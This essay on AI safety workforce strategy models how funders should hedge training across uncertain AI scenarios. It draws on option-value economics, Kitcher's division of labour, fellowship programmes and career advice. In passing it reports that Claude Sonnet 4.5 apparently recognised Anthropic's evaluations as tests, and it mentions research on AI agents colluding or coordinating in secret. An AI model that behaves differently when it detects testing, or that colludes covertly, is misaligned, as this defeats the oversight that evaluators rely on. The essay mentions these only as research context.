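*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2025) reports a similar effect in a business experiment, in which 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble developed product ideas, alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Technical staff working without AI tended to propose technical ideas and commercial staff commercial ones, but this difference largely disappeared among those who used AI. However, developing a product idea is a much smaller task than building a research career, and the participants only had to produce good work that day,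 not become experts in each other's subjects.

AI can even get in the way of learning. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to work with a software library they didn't know. Those with an AI assistant scored 50% on a test afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one, and weren't significantly faster. People who asked the assistant for explanations learned more than those who let it write the code. The physicist could therefore finish her retraining with an impressive project and little understanding of it, which would be a serious problem if her new job were to check AI's work.

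How much AI helps a researcher who changes field depends on how well her judgement carries over to the new field. Suppose that technical skill and judgement matter equally there, and that she has 40% of a specialist's technical skill and either 80% or 50% of the specialist's judgement. Now suppose AI gives both of them the same technical skill, and judgement comes to make up 80% of the job.

| Newcomer's output as a share of a specialist's | Judgement 80% as good | Judgement 50% as good |
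|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 60% | 45% |
| With AI | 84% | 60% |

In these invented figures, AI reduces the disadvantage of changing field in both columns, so pivot penalties measured before 2020 may overstate the penalties of the next few years. AI also widens the difference between the columns. Someone who moves from one kind of neural network to another would probably be in the first column, and someone who moves to treaty design in the second.

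AI doesn't yet solve the shortage of mentors. It could explain the basics of agent foundations to a hundred people at once, so a theorist could spend less time with each. But employers want someone whose judgement they trust to vouch for a candidate, and models that do little better than chance at judging proposals are poor substitutes for that person.

The length of retraining is also a bigger problem than before. During an 18-month course, METR's time horizon would grow about 32-fold at its current pace. The physicist would have to choose her new subject based on what AI will still be unable to do when she finishes, and recent forecasts of that have been poor.

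In the earlier lock-in example, she stayed in work worth 60 because moving to work worth 100 would have cost her 50. Suppose AI cuts the value of her present work to 20 and the cost of moving to 30. She would now move if the other work were still worth more than 50. If AI had also cut the value of the other work to 45, she would stay in work worth 20, even though moving would cost her much less than before.

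## What a more varied skill base is worth

A funder can't know which skills will stay valuable as AI improves, but still has to decide what next year's newcomers should learn. If some of them learn something other than experiments on language models, the field will have people ready in case the dominant scenario turns out to be wrong, though they will be less useful than they could have been if it turns out to be right. Economists have studied such trade-offs since the 1970s, mostly in decisions about forests and factories.

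### Where option value comes from

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, examined decisions to develop land when the environmental costs are uncertain. Claude Henry published a similar analysis that year. An owner who keeps a forest this year can still clear it next year, but one who clears it now can't get it back. In an example from OECD's *Quasi-option value*, keeping the forest for good turns out to be worth either 320 or 60, while keeping it for now and clearing it later is worth 140. If the owner waits to find out, she can keep the forest in the first case and clear it in the second, getting 140 instead of 60.

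Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the general formula. For two courses of action worth X and Y, and with E for the average over everything that might happen, it is

option value = E[max(X, Y)] − max(E[X], E[Y])

Suppose the physicist can take a job worth 60 for certain, or one that will turn out to be worth either 100 or nothing, with equal chances. If she has to choose now, she takes the first and gets 60. If she can find out what the second is worth before choosing, she gets 100 half the time and 60 the other half, which averages 80. Being able to choose later is worth 20 to her, even if she doesn't mind risk. But if she would learn nothing by waiting, she would take the first job anyway, and being able to choose later would be worth nothing.

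Waiting usually has a downside too. In an example from *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990), a company can spend $800 on a factory that makes one widget a year forever. Widgets sell for $100 today, and from next year they will sell for either $150 or $50, with equal chances. At 10% interest, building now brings an average profit of $300 in today's money. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises brings an average of $386, even after losing a year's sales, so the flexibility is worth $86. If the factory cost less than $642, the lost sales would outweigh the benefit of waiting, and the company should build at once.

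Dixit and Pindyck developed this approach in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) for many business decisions, including whether to hire more staff. Fisher shows that their option value is formally the same as the one in environmental economics.

Option value isn't always large. The OECD describes a study of forests in Costa Rica in which option value justified some extra conservation, but mattered much less than estimating the forests' ordinary value correctly. But in a survey about water quality at a lake in Iowa, the price people put on losing the chance to learn more was over 75% of what they would pay for the improvement.

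### Do the conditions hold in AI safety?

Flexibility is valuable when the future is uncertain, a choice is hard to reverse, and information will arrive in time to act on it. The future of AI is uncertain. How hard it is to reverse a choice of training depends on how different the person's new work would be from the old. Pindyck counts new workers as a partly irreversible investment because hiring, training and firing them is expensive, but a week spent learning about transformers is a small commitment.

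Whether researchers find out in time depends on the kind of surprise. If powerful AI is late, the field will learn this by waiting. Researchers will also notice if AI takes over the experiments, since they will be using it. A change in the threat model could be much harder to see. Someone who knew that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had passed Anthropic's tests, but not that it had apparently recognised them as tests, might have moved away from misalignment work for a bad reason.

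The field also can't wait as the owner of the forest can. A newcomer who puts off choosing a subject for a year loses a year of work, and there may not be many years left. The nearest substitute for waiting is to have some people ready for each scenario. The field can still see what happens in 2027 before deciding what the 2028 newcomers should learn.

Shah and colleagues use uncertainty to support the opposite emphasis. They prefer safety measures that developers can apply at any time, because a broad range of timelines is plausible. This is sensible insurance for one company, since slower research can wait until it turns out that there is time for it. But if every organisation reasons like this, they all put off the slower research.

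Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) accepts part of that reasoning. People working on problems that matter on short timelines form a community that could later take up other problems. But some work that would be useful on long timelines has to start early, so putting it off has a downside.

### A simple calculation

Suppose there are only two possible scenarios. A is the dominant scenario and has probability p, and B needs different work and has probability 1 − p. A share s of researchers trains for B in advance, and the rest train for A. When it becomes clear which scenario is real, everybody works on it, but those who trained for the other one produce only a fraction k of what a specialist does, where k is their retained productivity.

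If a specialist counts as 1, the field's strength is 1 − s + ks in scenario A and s + k(1 − s) in scenario B. Suppose too that each doubling of strength adds the same amount of value, which is what logarithmic returns mean. The expected value is then

p·ln(1 − s + ks) + (1 − p)·ln(s + k(1 − s))

Training slightly more people for B lowers the field's strength in A and raises it in B by the same amount. With logarithmic returns, a small change is worth its size divided by the strength that is already there. At the best share, the expected loss in A equals the expected gain in B:

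p/(1 − s + ks) = (1 − p)/(s + k(1 − s))

Multiplying out and collecting the terms in s gives s(1 − k) = 1 − p − pk, so

s = (1 − p − pk)/(1 − k)

If this is negative, the best share is zero.

| Probability of A | k = 0 | k = 0.1 | k = 0.2 | k = 0.3 | k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 1% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 20% | 13% | 5% | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | 30% | 26% | 20% | 13% | 0 |
| 60% | 40% | 38% | 35% | 31% | 20% |

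When nobody can retrain, the field should divide its researchers between A and B in proportion to their probabilities. As retraining gets easier, the share for B falls, and it reaches zero when k equals (1 − p)/p. A funder who is 80% sure of A should train about 13% of researchers for B if k is 0.1, and nobody if k is 0.25 or more. If the funder is only 60% sure of A and k is 0.3, the share is about 31%.

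So it can be right to train everyone for one scenario even if the other has a one in five chance of happening. This holds even if the people who then switch to new work produce only a quarter of what a specialist would.

The benefit is fairly modest even where some hedging is worthwhile. With an 80% chance of A and a k of 0.1, training 13% of researchers for B lowers the field's strength in A from 100% to 88% and raises its strength in B from 10% to 22%. Overall, this is worth as much as making the whole field 5.7% larger, or adding about 35 people to a technical field of 620. With a 60% chance of A and a k of 0.3, hedging is worth about 46 more people. These gains are useful, but a funder who could recruit 50 good researchers for the same money should probably do that instead.

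### How much time is left

Retained productivity depends on how long the new work will matter. If retraining uses up part of the remaining time and people then work at some fraction of a specialist's output,

k = (1 − retraining time ÷ time remaining) × later productivity

and k is zero if the retraining takes longer than the time that remains. With nine months of retraining and 70% productivity afterwards, k is about 0.18 if one year remains and 0.6 if five do. In a field of 620 people who had all trained for the wrong scenario, that is like having 109 specialists in the first case and 369 in the second.

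The next table compares this medium-sized move with a large one, such as a move into policy, which takes 24 months and leads to 65% productivity. Both sets of figures fall within the redeployment ranges estimated earlier.

| Years remaining | k, medium move | Share for B if A is 80% likely | Share if A is 60% likely | k, large move | Share if A is 80% likely | Share if A is 60% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
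| 1 | 0.18 | 7% | 36% | 0 | 20% | 40% |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0 | 24% | 0 | 20% | 40% |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0 | 18% | 0.22 | 3% | 34% |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0 | 11% | 0.39 | 0 | 27% |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0 | 3% | 0.52 | 0 | 18% |

For someone who is 80% sure of the dominant scenario, preparing for a medium move is worthwhile only if the surprise would leave less than about 14 months. For a large move, the limit is a little over three years.

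A longer timeline makes the old training less suitable, but it also gives people time to retrain. If AI is late and still resembles today's language models, most researchers won't have to retrain much anyway. In a growing field, most members after five years would also be people who joined after the training changed. Even if there is a 25% chance that AI won't have transformed the world by 2035, training many people now for that possibility looks like poor value.

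The most damaging surprise would be a change in the threat model with little time left to respond. Suppose it became clear in 2028 that the main danger was a government using AI to seize power, and that the field had 18 months to help prevent it. An interpretability researcher who needed two years to become useful in policy would not be ready in time to help, however willing or well funded she was. The field would have to rely on people who already knew the subject.

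Training specialists in advance helps only if they are ready before they are needed. A policy specialist who starts a two-year training in December 2026 will not finish in time to help with a crisis in 2027. The 2026 report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* similarly warns that, on the shortest credible timelines, many of the measures it describes may not mature in time. Hedging helps most if the surprise comes late enough for the specialists to be ready but leaves too little time for anyone else to catch up.

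Skills that take many years to build are an exception to the rule that a field with a long timeline can correct its mix of skills later. Suppose a kind of mathematics takes six years to learn and people who learn it late reach 70% of a specialist's output. With five years remaining, k would still be zero, and someone who was 80% sure of A should want 20% of the field to have this skill already. That share would fall to zero only with more than about nine years remaining. But if the field can hire trained mathematicians, the relevant figure is how long they take to learn about AI, which is much less than six years.

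### Changing the assumptions

Several of the assumptions matter as much as the probabilities do. The next table changes them one at a time.

| Assumption | Share for B (A 80% likely, k = 0.1) | Share for B (A 60% likely, k = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Original calculation | 13% | 31% |
| Work in B matters twice as much | 30% | 63% |
| Work in B matters half as much | 2% | 4% |
| Each doubling of strength adds 41% more than the last | 0 | 14% |
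| Each doubling adds half as much as the last | 30% | 41% |
| Nobody can tell which scenario is real | 20% | 40% |
| In B, outsiders add a tenth of the field's full strength | 4% | 23% |
| B is four equally likely scenarios, each needing different skills | 0 | 0 |

Doubling the stakes in B has the same effect on the best share as doubling its odds relative to A. It isn't obvious which scenario has the higher stakes. In what it calls a rough research note, Forethought estimates that a future without an AI takeover would be 30% to 50% more valuable if AI research becomes fully automated by 2035 instead of 2027. The main reason is that the later date carries less risk of extreme concentration of power. But Forethought expects more opportunities to reduce takeover risk on the shorter timeline, at least for people who can start work immediately. Even 50% higher stakes in the later scenario wouldn't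 justify much advance training if people had five years to retrain.

The rate of diminishing returns is harder to estimate and probably differs between subjects. If the fortieth team testing models for deception learns almost nothing, the field loses little by moving it to another subject, and the best share for B is high. If each additional researcher were as useful as the last, the field should train everyone for the more likely scenario, whatever the value of k.

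Option value disappears if no signal ever arrives, because nobody would know when to use the option. Variety is still worth having in that case because some people will be doing the right work without knowing it. A late signal is an intermediate case. With two years remaining and nine months of retraining, k is 0.44 and a funder who is 80% sure of A shouldn't hedge. If the field takes a year to agree that the scenario has changed, k drops to 0.09 and the best share for B rises from zero to 14%. Faster agreement would therefore save some of the cost of training people in advance.

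The last row of the table is the biggest problem for the lock-in argument. If the dominant scenario has a 20% chance of failing, the chance that the field will need any particular replacement is smaller, because it might need theorists, treaty designers, security engineers or people who understand groups of interacting agents. If each of these has a 5% chance and k is 0.1, none of them is worth preparing for, although a single alternative with a 20% chance would justify preparing 13% of the field for it.

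This counts against training specialists for every possible surprise, but not against skills that are useful in several scenarios. The original calculation assumes that someone who trained for B loses as much by moving to A as someone going the other way. Let a be what people who trained for B retain in A, and b what people who trained for A retain in B. The best share becomes

s = (1 − p)/(1 − a) − pb/(1 − b)

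With an 80% chance of A and both values at 0.3, the best share is zero. If a is 0.7 instead, the best share rises to 32%. A physicist who kept up her mathematics while learning to run experiments could be this second kind of hedge, because she would give up only part of her usefulness in the dominant scenario.

This also matters if the surprise is that AI takes over the experiments. Good judgement about research takes years to develop and is also useful if the dominant scenario turns out as expected, so a would be high and b low. The formula then gives a very large share, 67% if A is 80% likely, a is 0.7 and b is zero. The field couldn't train that many because it has too few mentors and can't reliably recognise the right people. But the result suggests that the shortage of connectors deserves more attention than the shortage of specialists for any single alternative.

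Compared with these figures, the present mix of people looks less lopsided than premise 1 might suggest. People working on governance, policy, forecasting and advocacy make up about 44% of the whole AI safety field, more than the calculation gives for a single alternative in any row of the original table. Many of them work on questions that would be no help in a particular crisis, but the field already has a substantial hedge against a problem that needs an institutional response.

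Theory, by contrast, makes up about 2% of the technical field. If there is a 10% chance that the field will need theorists and have no time to train them, the best share of theorists is 10%, or about 62 people. But if outside mathematicians could supply a tenth of the field's full strength then, the best share would be only 1%. The number of theorists to train now depends heavily on how many mathematicians would come when asked, which nobody has measured.

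### Why individuals choose too little variety

Even if funders knew the best share, researchers choosing for themselves might not produce it. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography or build toy models and guess. They all agree that X-rays are more promising, so they all use them and never find the structure.

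Kitcher gives a formula for the chance that a method succeeds when n people use it. The chance rises quickly with n at first and then levels off. As an illustration, suppose there are 100 chemists, the chance is 0.6(1 − e^(−0.05n)) for X-rays and 0.3(1 − e^(−0.05n)) for toy models, and only one of the methods can work. If everyone uses X-rays, the community has a 60% chance of success. If 57 use X-rays and 43 build models, it has an 83% chance, though each of the 43 is using a method she thinks is worse.

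Suppose there is a prize, and everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of winning it. As X-rays become crowded, some chemists will do better by moving to toy models, where they would have fewer rivals. With the same numbers as before, they stop moving when 72 use X-rays and 28 build models, which gives the community an 81% chance of success. Chemists who care only about winning the prize therefore come much closer to the best arrangement than chemists who each choose the method most likely to be right.

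AI safety has competition of this kind for jobs, but the competition doesn't reward preparation for an unlikely scenario as well. In the case with an 80% chance of A and a k of 0.1, suppose nobody has trained for B. A specialist would then be worth ten times as much in B as in A, because specialists in B would be scarce. If pay reflected this, someone who trained for B could expect 2.08 times a normal salary, compared with 1 for someone who trained for A, and people would train for B until the difference disappeared. But few employers would pay ten times the normal salary in an emergency. If pay stayed on the normal scale, training for B would bring an average of 0.28 times a normal salary and training for A 0.82, so nobody would train for B.

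Daron Acemoglu's *Diversity and Technological Progress* (2011) describes another reason that markets neglect alternatives. A company that improves a technology that won't be profitable for ten years will probably see a rival improve on it before then, and the rival will collect most of the profit. Companies therefore prefer technologies that pay now, even when society would gain from more work on the others. In AI safety, someone who in 2027 designs a way to verify compliance with treaties might find that by 2032, when governments want one, others have built on her work and gained the jobs and the reputation.

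In Acemoglu's account, researchers with unusual interests or beliefs partly correct this, because they work on alternatives regardless of profit. Kitcher gives the example of Alexander du Toit and a few other geologists, who kept developing the theory of continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s, when geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force could move the continents. That may have been unreasonable of them as individuals, but it was good for geology. The theorists who kept working on agent foundations after MIRI gave it up could be useful in the same way, even if most people in AI safety are right to think that their work won't succeed.

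### The danger of spreading too thin

Variety can also leave every group too small to achieve anything. Kitcher considers a second kind of return, in which progress is slow until a method has enough people, then speeds up, and finally levels off. If a method needs M people to reach its full potential, n people achieve this share of it:

3(n/M)² − 2(n/M)³

Suppose a subject needs 50 people to reach its full potential, and that 25 would achieve half of that potential but five only about 3%. If only one of ten subjects will turn out to matter, a funder who spreads 50 people evenly across them is certain to have about 3% of what the field needs. Putting all 50 into one subject chosen at random gives a higher average result, with a 10% chance of having everything and a 90% chance of having nothing. Kitcher also finds that everyone should use the better method if even the whole field isn't enough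 to bring one method to its full potential.

The same kind of return can trap a field in its current subject. One person who leaves a large group for a subject nobody else works on achieves almost nothing there, so nobody leaves, even if everyone would be better off with twenty people in the new subject. Kitcher suggests that laboratory directors can help because they can move a whole group together. Google DeepMind's interpretability team did something like this when it gave up its focus on sparse autoencoders and most of its members continued to work together.

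The five theory groups counted in September 2025 had between one and five people each. If theory needs close to 50 people on one approach, these groups are much too small, and merging them could do more good than adding a sixth. But theorists need little equipment, they can increasingly have AI do the proofs, and the groups disagree about which approach is right. It isn't clear that theory needs a critical mass like this.

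A group too small to solve a problem may still be able to teach others about it. The calculations above treat k as fixed, but it depends partly on whether anyone is available to train the people who move. Suppose k is 0.1 if nobody works on B, but 0.2 if 2% of the field (about a dozen people) is there to act as mentors. If A is 80% likely, those mentors are worth as much as making the whole field 15% larger. Training 13% of the field (about 80 people) for B, without improving anyone else's retraining, was worth only 5.7%.

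## Ways to keep options open

If a dozen specialists can make it much easier for everyone else to switch research topics, funders need ways to find and keep such people. Besides training specialists, funders could hedge by broadening everyone's training, paying people for longer while their judgement develops, hiring experienced people from other professions, or holding money back until it is clearer what to spend it on.

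### A few specialists in other approaches

Principles of Intelligence, a nonprofit formerly called PIBBSS, recruits researchers from other disciplines. Since 2022 its fellows have worked with mentors for about three months on projects that connect their field with AI safety. *Apply to the inaugural PIBBSS winter research fellowship* (2026) lists ecology, linguistics and media studies among the relevant subjects, alongside mathematics and physics. The first winter cohort, in Cape Town, has room for about 20 fellows, who get $3,000 a month plus accommodation, office meals and flights. The fellowship is aimed at doctoral students and postdocs, whose training other funders have already paid for.

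The fellowship has just over 73 alumni, compared with 631 for MATS. Some have gone to Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute or universities, and others have founded their own organisations. So people from unusual fields can get safety jobs, but it is less clear that they keep using the ideas and methods of those fields. An evolutionary biologist who joins an AI company may end up running the same experiments as everyone else. To find out whether this hedge works, a funder would have to check what the alumni were working on three years later.

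The Cooperative AI Foundation funds research on how AI systems and people might cooperate or come into conflict. It chose 14 doctoral fellows from 240 applications, according to its *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* (2026). All of them get yearly budgets for computing and conferences, and the highest-ranked also get up to $40,000 a year for up to three years. One fellow will look for the circuits that let AI agents coordinate in secret. Another will build a test environment with decoy agents designed to draw out collusion.

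This work would be useful if the danger came from many interacting agents. Three of the 14 fellows also went through MATS, and one of those three uses interpretability to study collusion. They have applied the field's usual methods to a different threat, so they would lose little if the dominant scenario turned out to be right. As a hedge, this sacrifices less than learning entirely separate skills.

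The Alignment Project is much larger. The UK's AI Security Institute opened this fund in July 2025 with £15 million and invited researchers who "may have never considered this topic before". The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the fund received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and chose 60. By then new partners had brought the total to £27 million, or about £450,000 per project. Two recipients, the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, will apply the theory of incentives and information to controlling AI systems. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are working on a way to train models that makes the result easier to predict.

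This is some of the best evidence so far on whether outside experts will work on AI safety when asked, and the answer greatly affects how many theorists the field should train now. Hundreds applied, at least when the grants were large. But some recipients, such as LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, already worked on AI safety. Myers's study of biomedical grants also suggests that many of the others were already working on something close to the new topic.

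The sums are large for this field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimates that Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder of such work, spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. The British research agency ARIA has a £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI. The 2025 count of safety organisations listed ARIA as having one full-time employee, so it probably misses many academics this money supports. Theory's share of the technical field may therefore be higher than 2%.

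Funding for a hedge of this kind can end. The institute had promised a second round for summer 2026, but it now says on the fund's website, *The Alignment Project*, that applications are closed and a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely, though it expects to offer other academic grants. A mathematician who spent a year learning about AI on a grant may well go back to her old subject when the money ends.

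### Broader training for everyone

Iliad, an umbrella organisation for applied mathematics in AI alignment, runs a month-long course called the Intensive. *What is the Iliad Intensive?* compares it to ARENA but tells applicants to expect more mathematics and less coding. The April 2026 version had 20 modules, one a day, each with about 6.5 hours of learning. Topics included the theory of how networks learn, interpretability, agent foundations and debate.

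Iliad selects for mathematical strength. In the comments on *Announcing: Iliad Intensive + Iliad Fellowship*, someone asked whether a physics degree and some proof-based courses would be enough. The organisers replied that they would, and that "Claude can fill in the rest". The physicist could have taken the September course in London, between ARENA and MATS. *Announcing: Iliad's Fall 2026 Programs* (2026) offered participants $5,000 towards travel and housing.

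A day on agent foundations would show her what theorists work on and keep her using her mathematics. That might shorten her retraining later, but one day wouldn't make her a theorist. Participants in April mostly recommended the course, though the teaching was uneven and some disliked the choice of topics.

The main drawback of broad training is the time it takes. If 2,000 people a year did four extra weeks of it after their research fellowships, they would use about 150 person-years, roughly a quarter of the technical field's annual work. At Iliad's rate, their allowances would add $10 million. If only the roughly 130 people who join the technical field each year did the training, it would take ten person-years and $650,000. Training people broadly after they are hired would therefore take much less time and money, though employers would have to spare them for a month.

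Iliad also runs research fellowships in applied mathematics. *Announcing Iliad's new 2026 fellowships* (2026) adds three cohorts of 11 to 14 weeks before the end of the year and opens with the reason: "Timelines are short." So short timelines are speeding up training even in theory, which is a slow kind of research. That makes sense if a good mathematician can contribute within three months, but less so if theory is valuable mainly for what somebody understands after three years.

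### Longer posts and experienced recruits

Connectors need time, and the MATS Residency already gives some people up to two years. At the $7,680 a month that MATS pays during fellowship extensions, two years would cost about $184,000 per person, not counting computing or supervision. Much of that money would go to people who never become connectors, though a review after six months might save some of it.

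An organisation can instead hire somebody who has already spent those years elsewhere. Yvette Bourcicot is a senior fellow at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. According to IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows*, she has spent more than two decades in national security and technology policy, helped write the first US Department of Defense framework for governing AI-enabled weapons, and represented the United States in weapons negotiations at the United Nations. If governments suddenly wanted an AI treaty, she would have far less to learn than the physicist.

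Several people who run AI safety organisations have told interviewers that a good senior professional can learn enough about the field within weeks to do most non-research jobs. One reader was sceptical, because learning that fast would take more individual mentoring than most people get. Hiring may be a bigger obstacle than learning. In the same small set of interviews, personal connections were the most reliable way into such jobs, and managers who had always worked inside the field found an outsider's record hard to judge. An organisation could therefore choose someone like the physicist, whose referees it knows, over a former diplomat.

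### Money held in reserve

A reserve for retraining costs little until funders spend it. On the earlier estimate, $20 million would retrain about 100 people. Funders can also move fairly quickly, judging by the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* (2025). Applications opened on 30 July, full proposals were due on 15 October, and decisions were to follow three to five weeks later, or 14 to 16 weeks after applications opened.

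The timetable also gave each shortlisted applicant four weeks with a "research sponsor" who would help improve the proposal. Doing this for 101 applicants takes a lot of experts' attention, and money can't quickly produce more experts. According to 80,000 Hours' summary of an interview with its co-founder, Benjamin Todd, METR is also short of staff, with about 30 potentially valuable projects but only enough people to start one or two each quarter. At that rate, working through the list would take about four to seven and a half years.

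According to Forethought, people who can start work now have the most influence over takeover risk if AI comes soon, but money has more influence if AI takes somewhat longer, because funders would then have time to build organisations. On that view, today's researchers could concentrate on the near term while donors save for the longer term.

Donors would have to be careful about where they kept the savings. Forethought expects the AI safety community to be fairly rich if timelines are short, because the community has invested in AI companies, but it sees more risk on longer timelines that a slump would reduce the value of those companies. Savings held in AI shares could therefore lose much of their value just when slow AI progress made them useful.

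### Which hedge suits which surprise

The ratings in this table are judgements based on the evidence so far.

| Hedge | AI arrives late | The danger is different | AI runs the experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few specialists | Little, since others have time to learn | A lot, if they chose the right subject | Some, if they can pose problems for AI to solve |
| Broader training | Some | Some | Some |
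| Longer posts | Some | Some | A lot |
| Experienced recruits | Little | A lot, if the problem is institutional | Some |
| Money in reserve | A lot | Little, unless there is time to retrain | Some, if there is still human work to move to |

Cooperative AI's fellows and the economists in the Alignment Project belong mainly in the middle column. Iliad's course is broader training, and the mathematics it teaches would also help people understand proofs that AI produces. Principles of Intelligence draws on so many subjects that one of its fellows could be the right person in a crisis, although nobody can predict which one.

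If the danger changed, specialists and experienced recruits would help most, but only if someone had correctly guessed the kind of change.

### Career advice for short and long timelines

Unlike a funder, a person choosing a career can't divide herself between scenarios. In an interview with 80,000 Hours in May 2026, Todd described three of them. In the fastest, AI can do AI research within a couple of years, and artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do almost any job that doesn't need a body, follows by about 2030. In the second, bottlenecks delay AI that can do AI research until the early 2030s. In the third, the current approach reaches its limits and progress stalls, perhaps for decades.

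Some people argue for acting as if the shortest scenario were certain, since the world would be least prepared for it and each person's help would matter most. Todd thinks that if they are wrong, they probably won't have "burned too many bridges". But a student who has just started college can do little by 2029, while after ten years of working her way up in government, she might be able to help 10 or 100 times as much. As a compromise, Todd suggests planning for a date somewhat later than the shortest scenario. He thinks younger people should generally aim at the middle scenario, while established people can focus on the shortest.

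80,000 Hours' *Why AGI could be here soon and what you can do about it* turns this into rules of thumb. People under 24 should usually build up skills and contacts, people over 30 should use what they have, and those in between could do either. The guide also suggests that a year spent becoming 30% more productive is probably a good deal, because there will be important work to do for another 4 to 15 years. If N years remain, the year pays for itself when

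1.3 × (N − 1) > N

which means when N is more than about 4.3. With 15 years left, she would gain about 21%. With four left, she would lose slightly, unless the last years matter more than the early ones.

The guide tells everyone to have a backup plan in case AGI is late, and expects most people could go back to their old path after five years of learning about AI. That may be too optimistic for the physicist. Academic jobs were already scarce, and AI can now solve many of the problems she trained to work on.

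*Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines* suggests an exercise for newcomers who rush into short-timeline work without the skills to make a difference. The newcomer writes down how likely AGI is in 2027, 2032 and 2042, makes a plan for each year, and estimates how much good each plan would do if AGI came that year. She then multiplies each estimate by the year's probability and picks the plan with the highest result. Suppose the physicist gives the three years 50%, 30% and 20%, and thinks her plans would do 1, 3 and 4 units of good. The results are 0.5, 0.9 and 0.8, so she should plan for 2032 even though she thinks 2027 is more likely.

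Commenters found several problems with the exercise. One expected AGI within five years and thought the suggested dates would mislead people like him into not helping at all. Another thought newcomers overestimate how long they need, since some researchers had done useful work in their first year. A third pointed out that treating each date as certain gives no credit to a plan that would help her find out which date is right. The exercise also counts each plan as worthless in the other two years, although someone who prepared for 2027 would still know something useful in 2032.

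### Whether to start a doctorate

*Why you shouldn't do a PhD*, by someone who left a German doctoral programme, argues that most safety papers from universities change nothing. Students have little computing power, wait months for feedback, and often pick problems without knowing what AI companies need. A doctorate takes three to seven years and can harm students' mental health. Machine learning employers care more about good work than degrees, and the leads of the interpretability teams at Google and Anthropic have no graduate degree.

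The same piece also gives reasons to do a doctorate. Doctoral students are free to try ideas, watch them fail and get better at judging them, which is how people develop research taste. Doctoral places can be easier to get than safety jobs, and several years of stable employment help with visas. One commenter argued that people who want to do research should take a doctoral place if they can get one, because it is the easiest research funding to find without already having a doctorate, and students can still attend fellowships along the way.

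Whether a delay is worthwhile depends partly on AGI timelines. In early 2023, one careers adviser used a public forecast that gave a 41% chance of AGI arriving after January 2029. The adviser set aside a 9% chance that AGI already existed, and assumed that nothing done before the delay ended or after AGI arrived would be of any use. On that basis, a six-year delay would keep 45% of a career's value, so it would be worthwhile if it made the person a little over twice as effective.

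On Halstead's August 2026 forecast, there is a 20% to 40% chance that no automated coder will exist when a doctorate begun in late 2027 ends. By the same method, the doctorate would have to make someone 2.5 to 5 times as effective to be worthwhile. The real threshold is lower, because doctoral students do research during their training and their later work would still have some value if an automated coder existed.

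The adviser thought personal fit usually matters more than these other considerations. A critic replied that shorter timelines should still mean fewer doctorates overall, and that the community could estimate the right number. The adviser doubted that anyone should allocate talent centrally. This dispute applies only partly to the Cooperative AI Foundation's fellowship, because many fellows had already started their doctorates when the foundation chose them.

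### When a person and the field want different things

Suppose ten newcomers can each either run experiments, which adds 1 unit of useful work a year, or take a two-year post with a one in five chance of becoming a connector, who adds 10 units a year. If all ten run experiments, the field gets 10 units a year. If all ten take the posts, the expected result is two connectors and 20 units a year once the posts end, with about an 11% chance of getting no connectors.

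Each newcomer, however, has an 80% chance of finishing with two years of reading and few papers, in a job market that relies on references. Even if she cares about AI safety, she might sensibly choose the experiments, because she can't spread the risk over ten people as the field can. A funder could take on some of that risk by promising another year of pay to anyone who fails, while she builds a track record. That would cost about $740,000 for eight people at MATS's extension stipend.

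A person may also need a hedge that the field doesn't. The physicist might spend a day a week on mathematics in case AI takes over her experiments. But if the young mathematicians leaving universities could fill any gap in theory, the field would gain more if she spent that day on experiments too.

### The case for concentrating now

Preparing for several scenarios means dividing a limited number of mentors among them. If each mentor in a cohort has two fellows, moving ten mentors from experiments to more speculative subjects means 20 fewer people learn to run experiments. The field then has less help in the scenario most people expect, in return for more help in one that might have a 5% chance of happening.

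The speculative work may also be poor, and weak theory is hard to detect. A funder looking for variety may accept a weak proposal because it is different, and good researchers then have to spend time reading and criticising the results.

Concentrating now would also leave the field with capable people it could move later, and in the simple model the best share for a single alternative is often zero. So it seems reasonable for most new technical researchers to learn to run experiments first and change later if necessary.

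The plan works less well for things that take years to develop. *“Endgame safety” for AGI* rejects the argument for postponing work until researchers know more about how AGI works. They will know more later, but they may have very little time to use that knowledge. Forethought gives the example of supporting politicians who are running for junior offices, since some of them could hold senior ones by 2035. Starting in 2034 would be too late for them to gain the experience. Building a strong community of safety researchers in China would also take a long time.

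### What would count as a signal

Anyone who plans to switch later needs to know what sign to watch for. If AI were going to arrive late, growth in METR's time horizon would probably slow. The horizon now grows about tenfold a year. If it only doubled over twelve months, without a deliberate pause to explain the slowdown, funders would have good reason to start paying for slower research. In its guide, 80,000 Hours expects shortages of computing power and researchers to slow progress sometime around 2028 to 2032 if AGI hasn't arrived by then. Funders could respond at their next grant round, and a delay of a few months would do little harm.

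Hiring would show whether AI had taken over the experiments. If the employers that MATS interviews stopped asking for iterators, MATS could change whom it admits to its next cohort. If a model agreed with experienced researchers about safety proposals as often as other researchers do, that would be a warning that judgement was losing value too. AI companies would probably notice these changes first because they use unreleased models, so outsiders would depend on them to report the changes.

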